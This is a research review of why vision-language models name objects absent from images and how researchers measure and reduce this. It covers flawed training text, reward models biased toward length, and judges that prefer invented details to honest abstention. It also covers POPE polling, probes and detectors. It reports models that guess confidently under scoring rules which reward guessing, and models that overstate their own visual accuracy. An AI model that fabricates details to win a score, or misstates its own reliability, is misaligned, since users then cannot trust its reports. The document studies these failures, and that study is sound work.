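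Radiology reports include even more information that isn't in the image. A radiologist usually compares a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and says so in the report. For *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022), Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar searched a public collection of more than 220,000 reports for 18 words that can signal a comparison like this, such as "unchanged" and "previous", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. A few of these uses, such as "bony changes", don't refer to earlier scans. Models trained on such reports make similar comparisons even when they receive only the current X-ray. One wrote that the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest "are stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier X-ray.

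*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) tested whether training text causes a model to make false references to earlier reports. A program found references to earlier reports in 43.0% of the reports the paper's model generated. The researchers then deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model. The false references fell by 99.8%, while a measure of clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. Since the researchers changed only the text, this is strong evidence that the training text caused the false references.

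Newer medical models still make this error. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, give the example of a report containing the phrase "new from prior exam" when no earlier scan was available. They tried the opposite remedy, keeping the comparisons and giving the model the patient's earlier scans and other clinical information. This reduced false references by 12.2% in the findings section and by 18.0% in the summary.

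A comparison with an earlier scan differs from an invented bench because a single X-ray could never show a change over time. The people who captioned MSCOCO images mostly described what they could see, so training text that goes beyond the image probably explains much less of the hallucination there.

### Reward models and longer answers

Many current models are trained further to raise their score from a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. This training does not use CIDEr, but a reward model can have similar faults.

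The best-known bias in reward models is a preference for longer answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that the people comparing answers may associate length with quality, and the reward model learns the association. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, earlier work on text-only chatbots found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from this stage of training. However, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often do prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Attempts to remove the bias can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, but some newer ones favoured short wrong answers over correct ones.

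For image descriptions, it matters more whether the scorer checks the picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models as judges, a role in which they also supply training rewards. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and had to pick the answer that people had preferred. Removing the image lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on one benchmark and less than 5 on the other. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on the first.

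One question was about the name of a park. The first answer was, correctly, that the image did not show the name. The second was a name, with the claim that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although when asked the question directly, the same model answered that the name could not be determined.

This was a general pattern. Zou and colleagues separated the cases in which people preferred the more informative answer from those in which they preferred the less informative one, usually because it was more accurate. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 Vision were 41 to 59 points less accurate in the second group. When the researchers made the two answers equal in length, the gap was still 34 to 45 points, so length explains only part of it.

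A judge like this can reward a specific false detail more than an accurate admission that the image does not show the answer. In the threshold rule, the penalty c would be negative for some falsehoods, and any guess would earn more than abstaining. But Zou and colleagues tested the judges without training a captioning model on their verdicts, so it is unknown how much hallucination such rewards cause.

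### Guessing in language models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about language models in general. One part covers learning to predict text, and the other covers how researchers grade the finished models.

The first part connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of random false ones. Any language model can take this test if it counts a statement as true whenever its probability is above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

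error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the training text exceeds the cutoff and how often the model's own text does. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. The middle term is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. If both terms are close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will write false ones at least about 20% of the time.

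Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

The second part explains why later training does not remove the errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Here c = 0, so any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With g = 1, this penalty makes the threshold exactly t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

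Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested this proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring rule in the instructions. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but they were still overconfident. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

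Some of this carries over to images, but the result about birthdays mostly does not. A model does not have to memorise whether there is a fork on the table, because the picture shows it. The result still applies to things that the picture leaves out or the encoder cannot detect.

The general inequality carries over because it allows for a prompt, and the prompt can include an image. If a model cannot tell true captions of a picture from false ones, and its probabilities are well calibrated, it will sometimes write false ones. But the proof assumes that the training text is entirely valid, and that assumption fails for a radiology report whose earlier scans are missing. The proof also counts a long caption with one false object as an error, the same as a caption that is false throughout.

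The point about grading applies exactly to polling, since a yes-or-no test doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell". It applies less well to captions, because captioning scores do penalize guessing slightly. CIDEr deducts something for a wrong noun, and a caption can leave out a doubtful object and still earn points for everything else.

### Does cross-entropy favour plausible words?

The main objection to the five-step argument is that cross-entropy training does not reward plausibility at the expense of truth. In a diagram in their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues write that next-word prediction "optimizes plausibility, not correctness", which is too strong a claim for cross-entropy.

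Suppose a caption has reached "A plate of food with broccoli and a" for 100 photographs that look the same to the model. In 30 of them, the next word in the human-written caption was "fork". If the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.3, its average loss on whether the next word is "fork" is 0.61. The loss rises to 0.79 at a probability of 0.6 and to 1.64 at 0.9. It is lowest when the probability equals the real frequency, so training penalises setting the probability too high. If the model could tell which 30 photographs had a fork, the same loss would push the probability towards 1 for those and towards 0 for the rest.

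The false forks would then need another source, possibly weak visual evidence. Dai and colleagues paired the same text decoder and training loss with different image encoders. With an encoder that divides the image into patches 32 pixels wide, 17.9% of captions on MSCOCO contained a false object. The share fell to 14.7% with an encoder of almost the same size that uses 16-pixel patches, and to 11.6% with a larger encoder that uses 14-pixel patches. The differences therefore came from the image encoders rather than the training loss.

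Decoding is another possible source. In the example, sampling would write "fork" for about 30 of the 100 photographs, regardless of which ones had forks, and about 21 of those would be wrong. If "fork" has a probability of 0.3 and every other word has less, greedy decoding would write it for all 100 photographs and be wrong for 70 of them. Neither method can leave the object out at that point, because the sentence needs a noun after "and a". A perfectly calibrated model can therefore name an object to which it assigns a low probability.

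Later training can add errors of its own. Self-critical training does not aim for calibration, because the average score is highest when the model gives all the probability to the single caption with the best expected CIDEr. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and answers, can cause a different problem. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* notes that LLaVA-1.5 regularly starts a description with "This image features" and a later paragraph with "In addition to". A sentence that starts with "In addition to" has to mention more objects, even if there is nothing left to describe.

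Whether losing calibration is bad, though, depends on what the later training rewards. Kalai and Vempala (2023) observe in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such training often reduces false statements while making the model less calibrated.

The objection is largely right about ordinary captions. TopDown already had a false object in 8.4% of its captions before self-critical training raised the share to 13.6%, so rewarding CIDEr cannot have caused most of its errors. But two parts of the original argument still hold.

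Cross-entropy loss treats all wrong words alike. If the word in the human-written caption is "chair" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is the same whether the other 0.5 goes to "seat" or to "elephant". So when a model has limited capacity, the loss does not prioritize getting the objects right over getting the wording right.

The second is that cross-entropy calibrates a model to what people write, which may differ from what the image shows. A perfectly calibrated radiology model would write "unchanged" as often as radiologists do, but if it had no earlier scan to compare, the claim would be unfounded every time. A better encoder or a different way of choosing words would not fix this problem.

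Weak evidence and poor decoding are harder to tell apart because either can lead a model to mention the same nonexistent fork. In one experiment in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation*, LLaVA-1.5 described 500 images and was then asked whether each object it had named was in the image. It answered "no" about 10% of the time, and the results from object-detection programs tended to match those answers. The model had enough visual evidence to reject many of these objects, even though it had included them in its descriptions.

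## Whether the model can tell that the object is absent

When asked about the objects it has just described, LLaVA-1.5 answers that about a tenth of them are absent, so its captions alone cannot show what it can recognise. A model's captions can differ from its answers about particular objects, and both can differ from what researchers can work out from the numbers inside the network.

### Polling with yes-or-no questions

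In polling, the model answers questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" instead of writing a caption. Each answer is one word, so a program can score it without a synonym list, and the length of the model's captions doesn't matter. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known polling test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It has six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO photographs. Three are about objects the annotators labelled in the picture and three are about objects they did not, so the right answer is "yes" half the time.

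POPE has three versions of 3,000 questions each. They share the questions about present objects but choose the absent ones differently:

- The random version picks any categories that are not in the picture.
- The popular version picks the absent categories that are most common in the dataset.
- The adversarial version picks the absent categories that most often occur together with the objects in the picture.

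For an image of a plate of broccoli, the question might be about a surfboard in the random version, a car in the popular version and a fork in the adversarial version. Li and colleagues chose these versions after studying the captions of four vision-language models. Depending on the model, an average of 42% to 55% of the false objects in a caption were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO.

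These were their results for five models of early 2023:

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 69.0% |

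### Why the share of "yes" answers matters

A model that answers "yes" to all 3,000 questions gets the 1,500 about present objects right and the 1,500 about absent objects wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, although it has affirmed every absent object. A model that always answers "no" also scores 50%, and it never hallucinates. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, but on a balanced test the share of "yes" answers supplies what is missing:

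absent objects affirmed = "yes" answers − accuracy + 50%

This gives 100 − 50 + 50 = 100% for the model that always answers "yes". It gives about 16% for InstructBLIP on the random version, where 55.2% of the model's answers were "yes", and 45% on the adversarial version. InstructBLIP recognised present objects about equally well in both versions, so almost all of the fall in accuracy came from answering "yes" about absent objects that suited the scene.

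Better models can also have similar accuracy but make different errors. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 newer models on POPE in 2025. Averaged over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had an accuracy of 87.6% and PaliGemma-3B had 87.1%. But the InternVL model affirmed 20.7% of the absent objects, while PaliGemma-3B affirmed only 3.1%. PaliGemma-3B more often denied objects labelled present, at 22.7% compared with 4.1% for the InternVL model.

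POPE's main score, F1, hides the problem too. Like THRONE's score, it combines precision and recall, but it gives them equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Always answering "yes" gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7%. The InternVL model had a higher F1 than PaliGemma-3B, 88.8% against 85.7%, although it wrongly answered "yes" for nearly seven times as many absent objects.

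Li and colleagues argued that polling is more stable than counting false objects in captions. When they reworded the prompt in four ways, LLaVA's CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, while its F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to almost everything, and its F1 was close to the score for always answering "yes", which doesn't depend on the wording.

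A model's accuracy can improve without the model using any more information from the image. LLaVA-1.5 is biased toward "no", the opposite of its predecessor's bias, and answers "yes" to only 41% of the questions. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added the same constant to LLaVA-1.5's score for "yes" on all 9,000 questions. With the best constant, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.9%. A fix that only slightly changes how often a model answers "yes" can therefore be mistaken for one that helps it recognize what is in the image.

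### Wrong labels and current scores

POPE relies on MSCOCO's labels, and its questions about present objects have far more errors than those about absent ones. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels to make RePOPE, they found that 9.3% of the objects labelled present were not in the picture and that another 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, so a model that correctly said there was no laptop was marked wrong.

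Correcting the labels changed the ranking. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on average F1, while InternVL2.5-78B, which answers "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second. On the random version, most models turned out to have said "yes" to almost twice as many absent objects, because some "yes" answers previously counted as correct had matched a wrong label. The best models were about 95% accurate after the corrections, up from about 90%.

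By late 2026, many of the remaining errors on POPE were due to mistakes in the benchmark's labels. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that can answer from a single view of the image or look more closely. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous objects, and 56 were real errors, which put accuracy on the single-view answers at 98.0%. This figure excludes the questions that the system rated as less reliable and looked at again, but it suggests that POPE has little room left to separate strong models.

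### When captions and answers disagree

High polling scores do not guarantee accurate captions. Kaul and colleagues distinguish hallucinated objects in free descriptions from false answers to specific questions, and argue that POPE underestimates even the second type of hallucination.

A model's answers about which objects are present can differ greatly from what it writes in captions. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to essentially every POPE question about an absent object, but when Li and colleagues asked it for short captions, only 15% of them contained a false object, so its "yes" answers were almost no help in predicting what it would write. When Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to represent objects better, its answers to the hardest POPE questions improved by 6 points, but its captions hardly changed.

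Comparing the two error rates directly can mislead, however, because each caption has many chances to go wrong. Bendre and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to only 5.7% of POPE's questions about absent objects, while half of its captions contained a false object, even with greedy decoding. In Wang and Lai's test of the same model, the average image contained about three of the 80 MSCOCO categories, leaving 77 that a caption could falsely name. LLaVA-1.5 named an average of 0.86 of them per caption, or about 1%. By that measure, the captions had a lower error rate than the answers, although POPE's questions deliberately target likely objects and the two percentages are still not equivalent.

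A fair comparison has to use the same objects in the same pictures. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 described a living room as having a dining table and a potted plant on the floor. Neither was there, and the model answered "no" when asked about each one.

Han and colleagues then checked 100 such questions by hand for each of two models. The questions came from the models' own descriptions and covered objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Of LLaVA-1.5's answers about objects it had described, 94% of the denials and 97% of the confirmations were correct. Answers about attributes and relations were less reliable, at 74% to 82%.

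The sample is small, but the 94% is hard to explain as a general tendency to answer "no". Most objects LLaVA-1.5 describes are in the image, so random denials would usually have been wrong.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 and concluded that captions and answers mostly agree. InstructBLIP confirmed all 664 objects mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 confirmed 961 of 1,034 (93%), close to the 90% found later for LLaVA-1.5. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged under nine words and contained few false objects, so it had little to deny. And since most described objects are real, a model can confirm 90% of them and still reject many of the false ones.

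The share of false objects that the model rejects when asked is uncertain. If LLaVA-1.5 denies 10% of the objects it describes and 94% of those denials are right, it correctly rejects about 9% of the objects it describes. According to Wang and Lai's counts, 14% of its object mentions are false, or 26% if each object counts once per caption. Asking would then expose between about a third and two-thirds of the false objects. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different images and prompts. Han and colleagues' 97% suggests a higher share, but either way the model doesn't reject every false object.

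Han and colleagues suggest that short questions produce fewer errors because they involve so little language, which is similar to Xu and colleagues' reasoning about polling. A model can also answer "no" to a question, which it can't do when completing a half-finished sentence.

### What a linear probe measures

A vision-language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it in a series of layers before predicting the next word. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the input. To test for the presence of an object, they might use

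P(object present) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights that multiply the numbers in h one by one, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b but not the model. If the probe then predicts well at a certain layer on examples it has not trained on, the information is "decodable" there.

Bendre and colleagues applied this method to LLaVA-1.5 while testing contrastive decoding. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each of the 9,000 POPE questions, just before the model answered, and trained separate probes for each layer.

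One set of probes predicted whether the object was in the image. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen present object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe at layer 8 of 32 reached 95.8%. Another set used only the questions about absent objects and predicted whether the model would wrongly answer "yes". The probe at layer 12 reached 97.0% on this task.

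Bendre and colleagues conclude that the model has the information it needs well before it settles on the wrong answer. The probe's overall score for presence does not establish this, because LLaVA-1.5 answers most POPE questions correctly. A probe could score well across all 9,000 questions and still fail on the 257 absent objects that the model reported as present.

In the same study, among the questions that the model answered "yes", a probe for object presence scored objects in the image higher than absent ones about 88% of the time. The hidden states therefore seem to separate many false "yes" answers from true ones.

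That figure may be too high. POPE's three versions repeat the same 1,500 questions about present objects, so only 1,500 of the 4,500 such questions in the pooled data are distinct. Bendre and colleagues trained each probe on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. If copies of a question fell in both parts, the probe could have relied on some memorised answers instead of inferring them from the image.

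The object's name could also help the probe. If the probe learned only that people are usually present and toasters usually absent, it would do better than chance without using the picture. When the model received a noisy copy of the image, the probe still scored 78%. Some of that score probably comes from what remained visible through the noise, and some may come from the wording of the question.

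### Detectors that use internal signals

Several hallucination detectors use the same idea but score object words while the model writes a caption. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, compares seven of them.

Two measures use only the model's probabilities for the next word. The first is the negative logarithm of the chosen word's probability, which Zhou and colleagues used to measure uncertainty. The second is the entropy of all the probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many words.

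Three methods use hidden states. Internal Confidence applies the model's word-prediction step directly to the hidden states of the image patches and measures how strongly any patch predicts the object word. Contextual Lens measures the similarity between the word's hidden state and those of the patches. GLSim combines a similar measure with a comparison between the hidden states of the word and the end of the prompt.

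The last two use attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier position when it processes a word. SVAR adds up the attention to the image, and low values suggest a hallucination. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) adds up the attention to the words already in the caption, and high values suggest one. PAS is based on the idea that a word based mainly on earlier words is more likely to come from the language prior. If 50% of the attention went to the image, 20% to the prompt and 30% to the caption so far, SVAR would be 0.5 and PAS would be 0.3.

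The researchers tested the detectors on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, using CHAIR to decide which objects were false. They also tested a very simple baseline, the position of the word in the caption. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a false object scores higher than a real one.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average of six models |
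|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 72.2% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 70.3% |
| Entropy | 73.6% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Internal Confidence | 74.8% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| Contextual Lens | 82.3% | 67.4% | 53.9% | 73.2% |
| GLSim | 82.8% | 64.7% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| SVAR | 81.4% | 79.3% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| PAS | 83.4% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Position of the word | 83.2% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 79.7% |

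An object's position in the caption predicts whether it is false almost as well as the best detectors do, although position uses neither the image nor the meaning of the caption. It works because false objects tend to appear late in the caption. For newer models such as Qwen3-VL, attention-based detectors have a clearer advantage over position.

To find out whether the detectors were measuring a word's position in the caption, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object word and recalculated its score. In a second test, they replaced those sentences with uninformative ones, which removed the content but left the word in about the same place. Position accounted for 98% of the drop in PAS scores and 93% of the drop in SVAR scores, but only 20% of the drop in Contextual Lens scores. A late word has more of the caption before it, so attention to earlier words can increase even when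 the object is real.

The researchers also replaced the photograph with a blank grey image while keeping the original caption. A detector that depends on the picture should then do no better than chance. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Internal Confidence and the two probability-based detectors fell to chance or below, while SVAR and PAS barely changed. SVAR's result is odd because it is supposed to measure how much the model draws on the image. The other models showed the same pattern, with a few exceptions.

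This shortcut fails when hallucinated objects appear early in the caption. When the researchers prompted LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things in the picture first, it hallucinated objects earlier, and the accuracy of SVAR and PAS dropped almost to chance.

The internal signals contain some information that position does not. A classifier that combined all seven detectors with position reached an AUC of 89% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 83% for position alone. The hidden-state detectors and the word probabilities contributed to this improvement, but SVAR and PAS did not. However, the detectors were scored against CHAIR's labels, and NAME-Bench found that many of the detectors also flag objects that a caption mentions without asserting that they are present.

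### From "decodable" to "the model knows"

A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the model, which is not enough to show that the model knows the object is absent. A good enough program could also extract from a photograph's pixels whether there is a fork on the table, but we wouldn't say that the pixels know this. This is partly why researchers prefer linear probes. A weighted sum can do little processing of its own, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the processing.

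Even if a probe can detect from the hidden state that an object is absent, the model may not use that information. The probe's weights are not part of the model, and later layers may depend on other features of the hidden state. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the object's absence, as PAS does with position.

The order of the layers does not settle the question either. Presence became decodable at layer 8 and the false "yes" at layer 12. This would fit a model that detects the object's absence and then overrides it, but it would also fit one in which the two develop separately and the answer never depends on the information the presence probe found. The probes had different targets and training data, so the depths at which they succeed cannot be treated as stages of one process.

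A better test would be to change the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with absence, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no". If it did, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, this would be good evidence that the model uses the information. Bendre and colleagues probed the hidden states but did not change them, and they tested only one fairly old model on one benchmark.

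Their result also concerns answers to questions rather than captions. The question "Is there a fork in the image?" directs the model's processing to forks before the probe measures the hidden state. When the model has written "broccoli and a" in a caption, no fork has been mentioned, so the hidden state may not contain the same information. Bendre and colleagues leave free descriptions as an open question.

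For now, the model's denials are better evidence than the probes. When LLaVA-1.5 describes a dining table and then correctly answers that there isn't one, it has used the visual evidence without the help of a separately trained classifier. This shows that the model can use the evidence when asked. The evidence may not have been active while the model was writing the caption, so the experiments don't establish that it had detected the table's absence before the question.

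Fang and colleagues' four-stage study is a useful check on this explanation, because models that filled in a blank incorrectly had usually also failed at least one of the questions.

### Failures to see

Some errors remain when the model gets a direct question and plenty of time to answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading and smaller models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

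Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. Many of the errors therefore look like failures of perception, because more reasoning should have helped if a model had the visual details but drew the wrong conclusion from them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about visual tasks that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

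The 73% does not estimate how often poor vision causes mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. The share also depends on how many visual questions the test includes. The label "visual perception" describes the task and does not show whether the encoder or the decoder caused the mistake.

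The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. In every group of related questions, they succeeded at least once in four attempts. Part of these models' problem is therefore unreliable perception rather than a complete inability to see. Neither example is about an absent object, but miscounting mugs and reporting one that isn't there could have the same visual cause.

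A model that sees poorly could still avoid false claims if it could tell when its vision was unreliable. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 33 models to predict their accuracy on various kinds of visual task before attempting them. The open models predicted 84% on average and achieved 72%. Between two kinds of task, their predictions identified the harder one only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Most also predicted about the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three.

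The probabilities that the models gave to their own answers were more informative than their predictions. Kim and Moon let each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged those probabilities, without telling it which answers were right. They then removed the effect of tasks that are hard for every model, to isolate each model's particular weaknesses. The remaining correlation with accuracy was 0.26 for the answer probabilities and 0.12 for the predictions, which was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The confidence that the models stated in words after answering also gave little information about accuracy.

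So the models' probabilities contain some information about their weaknesses that their self-descriptions omit. The correlation of 0.26 is modest, though, and it applies to kinds of task rather than to single objects. Kim and Moon also asked about resistance to hallucination but left it out of the scoring because the available questions did not rank the models reliably.

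## Fixes that change what the model learns

Researchers have tried many changes to training to keep captions from mentioning absent objects. Each one also tests a suspected cause, because changing a real cause should make the error less common. But a model that writes shorter or vaguer captions will name fewer absent objects whatever the cause, so recall and caption length matter as much as the hallucination rate.

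### Changing which objects occur together

Surfboards often appear in photographs of beaches, so a captioning model may learn to mention a surfboard whenever an image shows a beach. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2022) tried to break such associations by changing the training captions.

They first gave two captioning models an extra input, a list of the objects in the image. One model was UpDown, which Rohrbach and colleagues called TopDown-BB, and the other was a newer one called AoA. The list came from MSCOCO's labels during training and from an object detector during testing. They then altered the captions in three steps:

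1. Remove the adjectives that describe objects, because "small" and "black" may suit a cat but not its replacement.
2. Replace one object with another from the 80 categories, so that "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog".
3. Make the same replacement in the list of objects.

The models trained on a random mixture of original and altered captions. In the version that reduced hallucination most, the program was more likely to pick replacements that had appeared less often with the other object in the caption. It updated its counts of object pairs after every swap so that no new pair became common.

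| Training | CHAIRs, UpDown | CHAIRs, AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With the list of objects | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With the list and swapped objects | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which gives the model better information about the image. Swapping objects added only 0.5 points for UpDown and 0.9 for AoA.

Another experiment suggests that swapping may not have weakened the associations at all. When Biten and colleagues removed the list at test time and left only the image features, UpDown hallucinated an object in 9.2% of captions when trained without swapping and 9.8% when trained with it. Weaker associations should have lowered that rate. When they removed the image features and left only the list, swapping cut the rate from 35.8% to 20.2%. The model seems to have learned to rely on the list, which was the only input that matched a swapped caption.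 The test is imperfect, though, because the models had always received both inputs in training.

Results for unusual object combinations give some support to the co-occurrence explanation. On images containing a pair of objects that rarely occur together, the original UpDown had a CHAIRs of 12.0%, compared with 10.1% overall. With a perfectly accurate list, swapping reduced the rate on these images from 5.0% to 3.5%, a larger drop than on all images (4.5% to 3.6%).

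Biten and colleagues did not report recall or caption length. To check that the captions had not become generic, they used a version of SPICE that scores distinctive captions higher, and the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Training on what is absent

Captions mostly describe what is in a picture, so training on them gives a model few examples of rejecting objects that are not there. One remedy is to add questions about absent objects to the training data, with "no" as the correct answer.

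In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested LRV, a model trained on 400,000 instructions written by GPT-4, including examples with negative responses. LRV named a false object in 32.3% of its image descriptions, compared with 63.0% for LLaVA. But LRV's developers had also limited the length of its answers. The two models were much closer in the share of object mentions that were false, at 22.3% for LRV and 29.5% for LLaVA, and LRV scored lowest for informativeness among the nine models tested. Human reviewers who checked a mixture of descriptions and answers found some kind of hallucination in 82.9% of LRV's responses, the highest rate of any model. Shorter answers therefore probably account for much of LRV's apparent advantage, though a comparison of different models cannot isolate the effect of the negative examples.

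Yu and colleagues trained a model called Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with answers written by people. After training, the share of its responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 65.1%, and the share with a wrong number fell from 26.0% to 17.1%. But the share with a false object went from 33.6% to 34.3%, a difference of one response out of 146. VQAv2 does not concentrate on absent objects, so this is not a direct test of training on negative examples. Still, the result is similar to what Xu and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5, whose answers to polling questions improved while its captions hardly changed.

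### Hiding the object words

In ordinary caption training, a model can often predict an object from the words before it. Dai and colleagues added a task that makes this harder. In each caption, they hid every object word on their list, so that "A dog lies on a couch" would become "A ___ lies on a ___", and trained the model to fill the gaps using the image and the remaining words. The model can no longer use "dog" to predict "couch", although "lies on a" still helps it guess.

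Adding a task in which the model fills in hidden object words to pretraining on Conceptual Captions cut CHAIRs on MSCOCO from 10.9% to 9.0%, a relative reduction of 17.4%. Hiding 15% of all words at random instead reduced it by only 1.7%, so the benefit came from concentrating on objects rather than from filling gaps in general. CIDEr rose from 122.3 to 124.5, so the captions did not become less like human ones, though they may have named fewer objects.

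The result fits the idea that models learn too little about the link between object words and the image. However, the hidden words came from the same category lists that Dai and colleagues used to count false objects, so the extra training may have helped less with objects outside those lists. With pretraining on Visual Genome, the hallucination rate was already lower and fell less, from 9.8% to 9.2%.

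### Changing the reward

If rewarding the wrong thing causes hallucination, a different reward should reduce it. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested this with MOCHa, a reinforcement learning method that combines two scores:

reward = α × fidelity + (1 − α) × adequacy − penalty for drifting

Fidelity measures whether the caption avoids contradicting the human reference captions. A language model estimates the probability p of a contradiction, and the score is 1 − 2p, averaged over the references. Adequacy measures how closely the caption's meaning matches the references, using BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors instead of their spelling. The weight α is normally 0.5, so the two scores count equally. The penalty grows as the model's word probabilities move away from their original values.

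They then removed parts of the reward, using the same captioning model, BLIP Large:

| Reward | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 138.4 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Adequacy only | 142.3 | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Fidelity only | 132.9 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Both | 139.6 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Both, without the penalty | 98.9 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Only the reward changed, so this is good evidence that the reward affects hallucination. Training for adequacy alone produced captions that matched the references better but named more objects that weren't in the image, much as training for CIDEr often does.

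The last row has the lowest hallucination rate but not the best captions. Without the penalty, the model described a painting of oranges, a pitcher and a candle as "a painting of some items", which is true but nearly useless.

On OpenCHAIR, which covers many more kinds of object, the full reward reduced the share of false objects only modestly, from 19.2% to 18.3%. One possible reason is that the fidelity score uses the reference captions, not the image. A caption that adds a mirror to a dresser does not contradict a reference that never mentions a mirror.

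*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* describes a reward that compares the objects in a caption with MSCOCO's labels for the image. The reward is calculated as F1, which combines precision and recall and is also used for POPE. The researchers trained InstructBLIP with this reward and, for comparison, with one based only on achieving a low CHAIRi.

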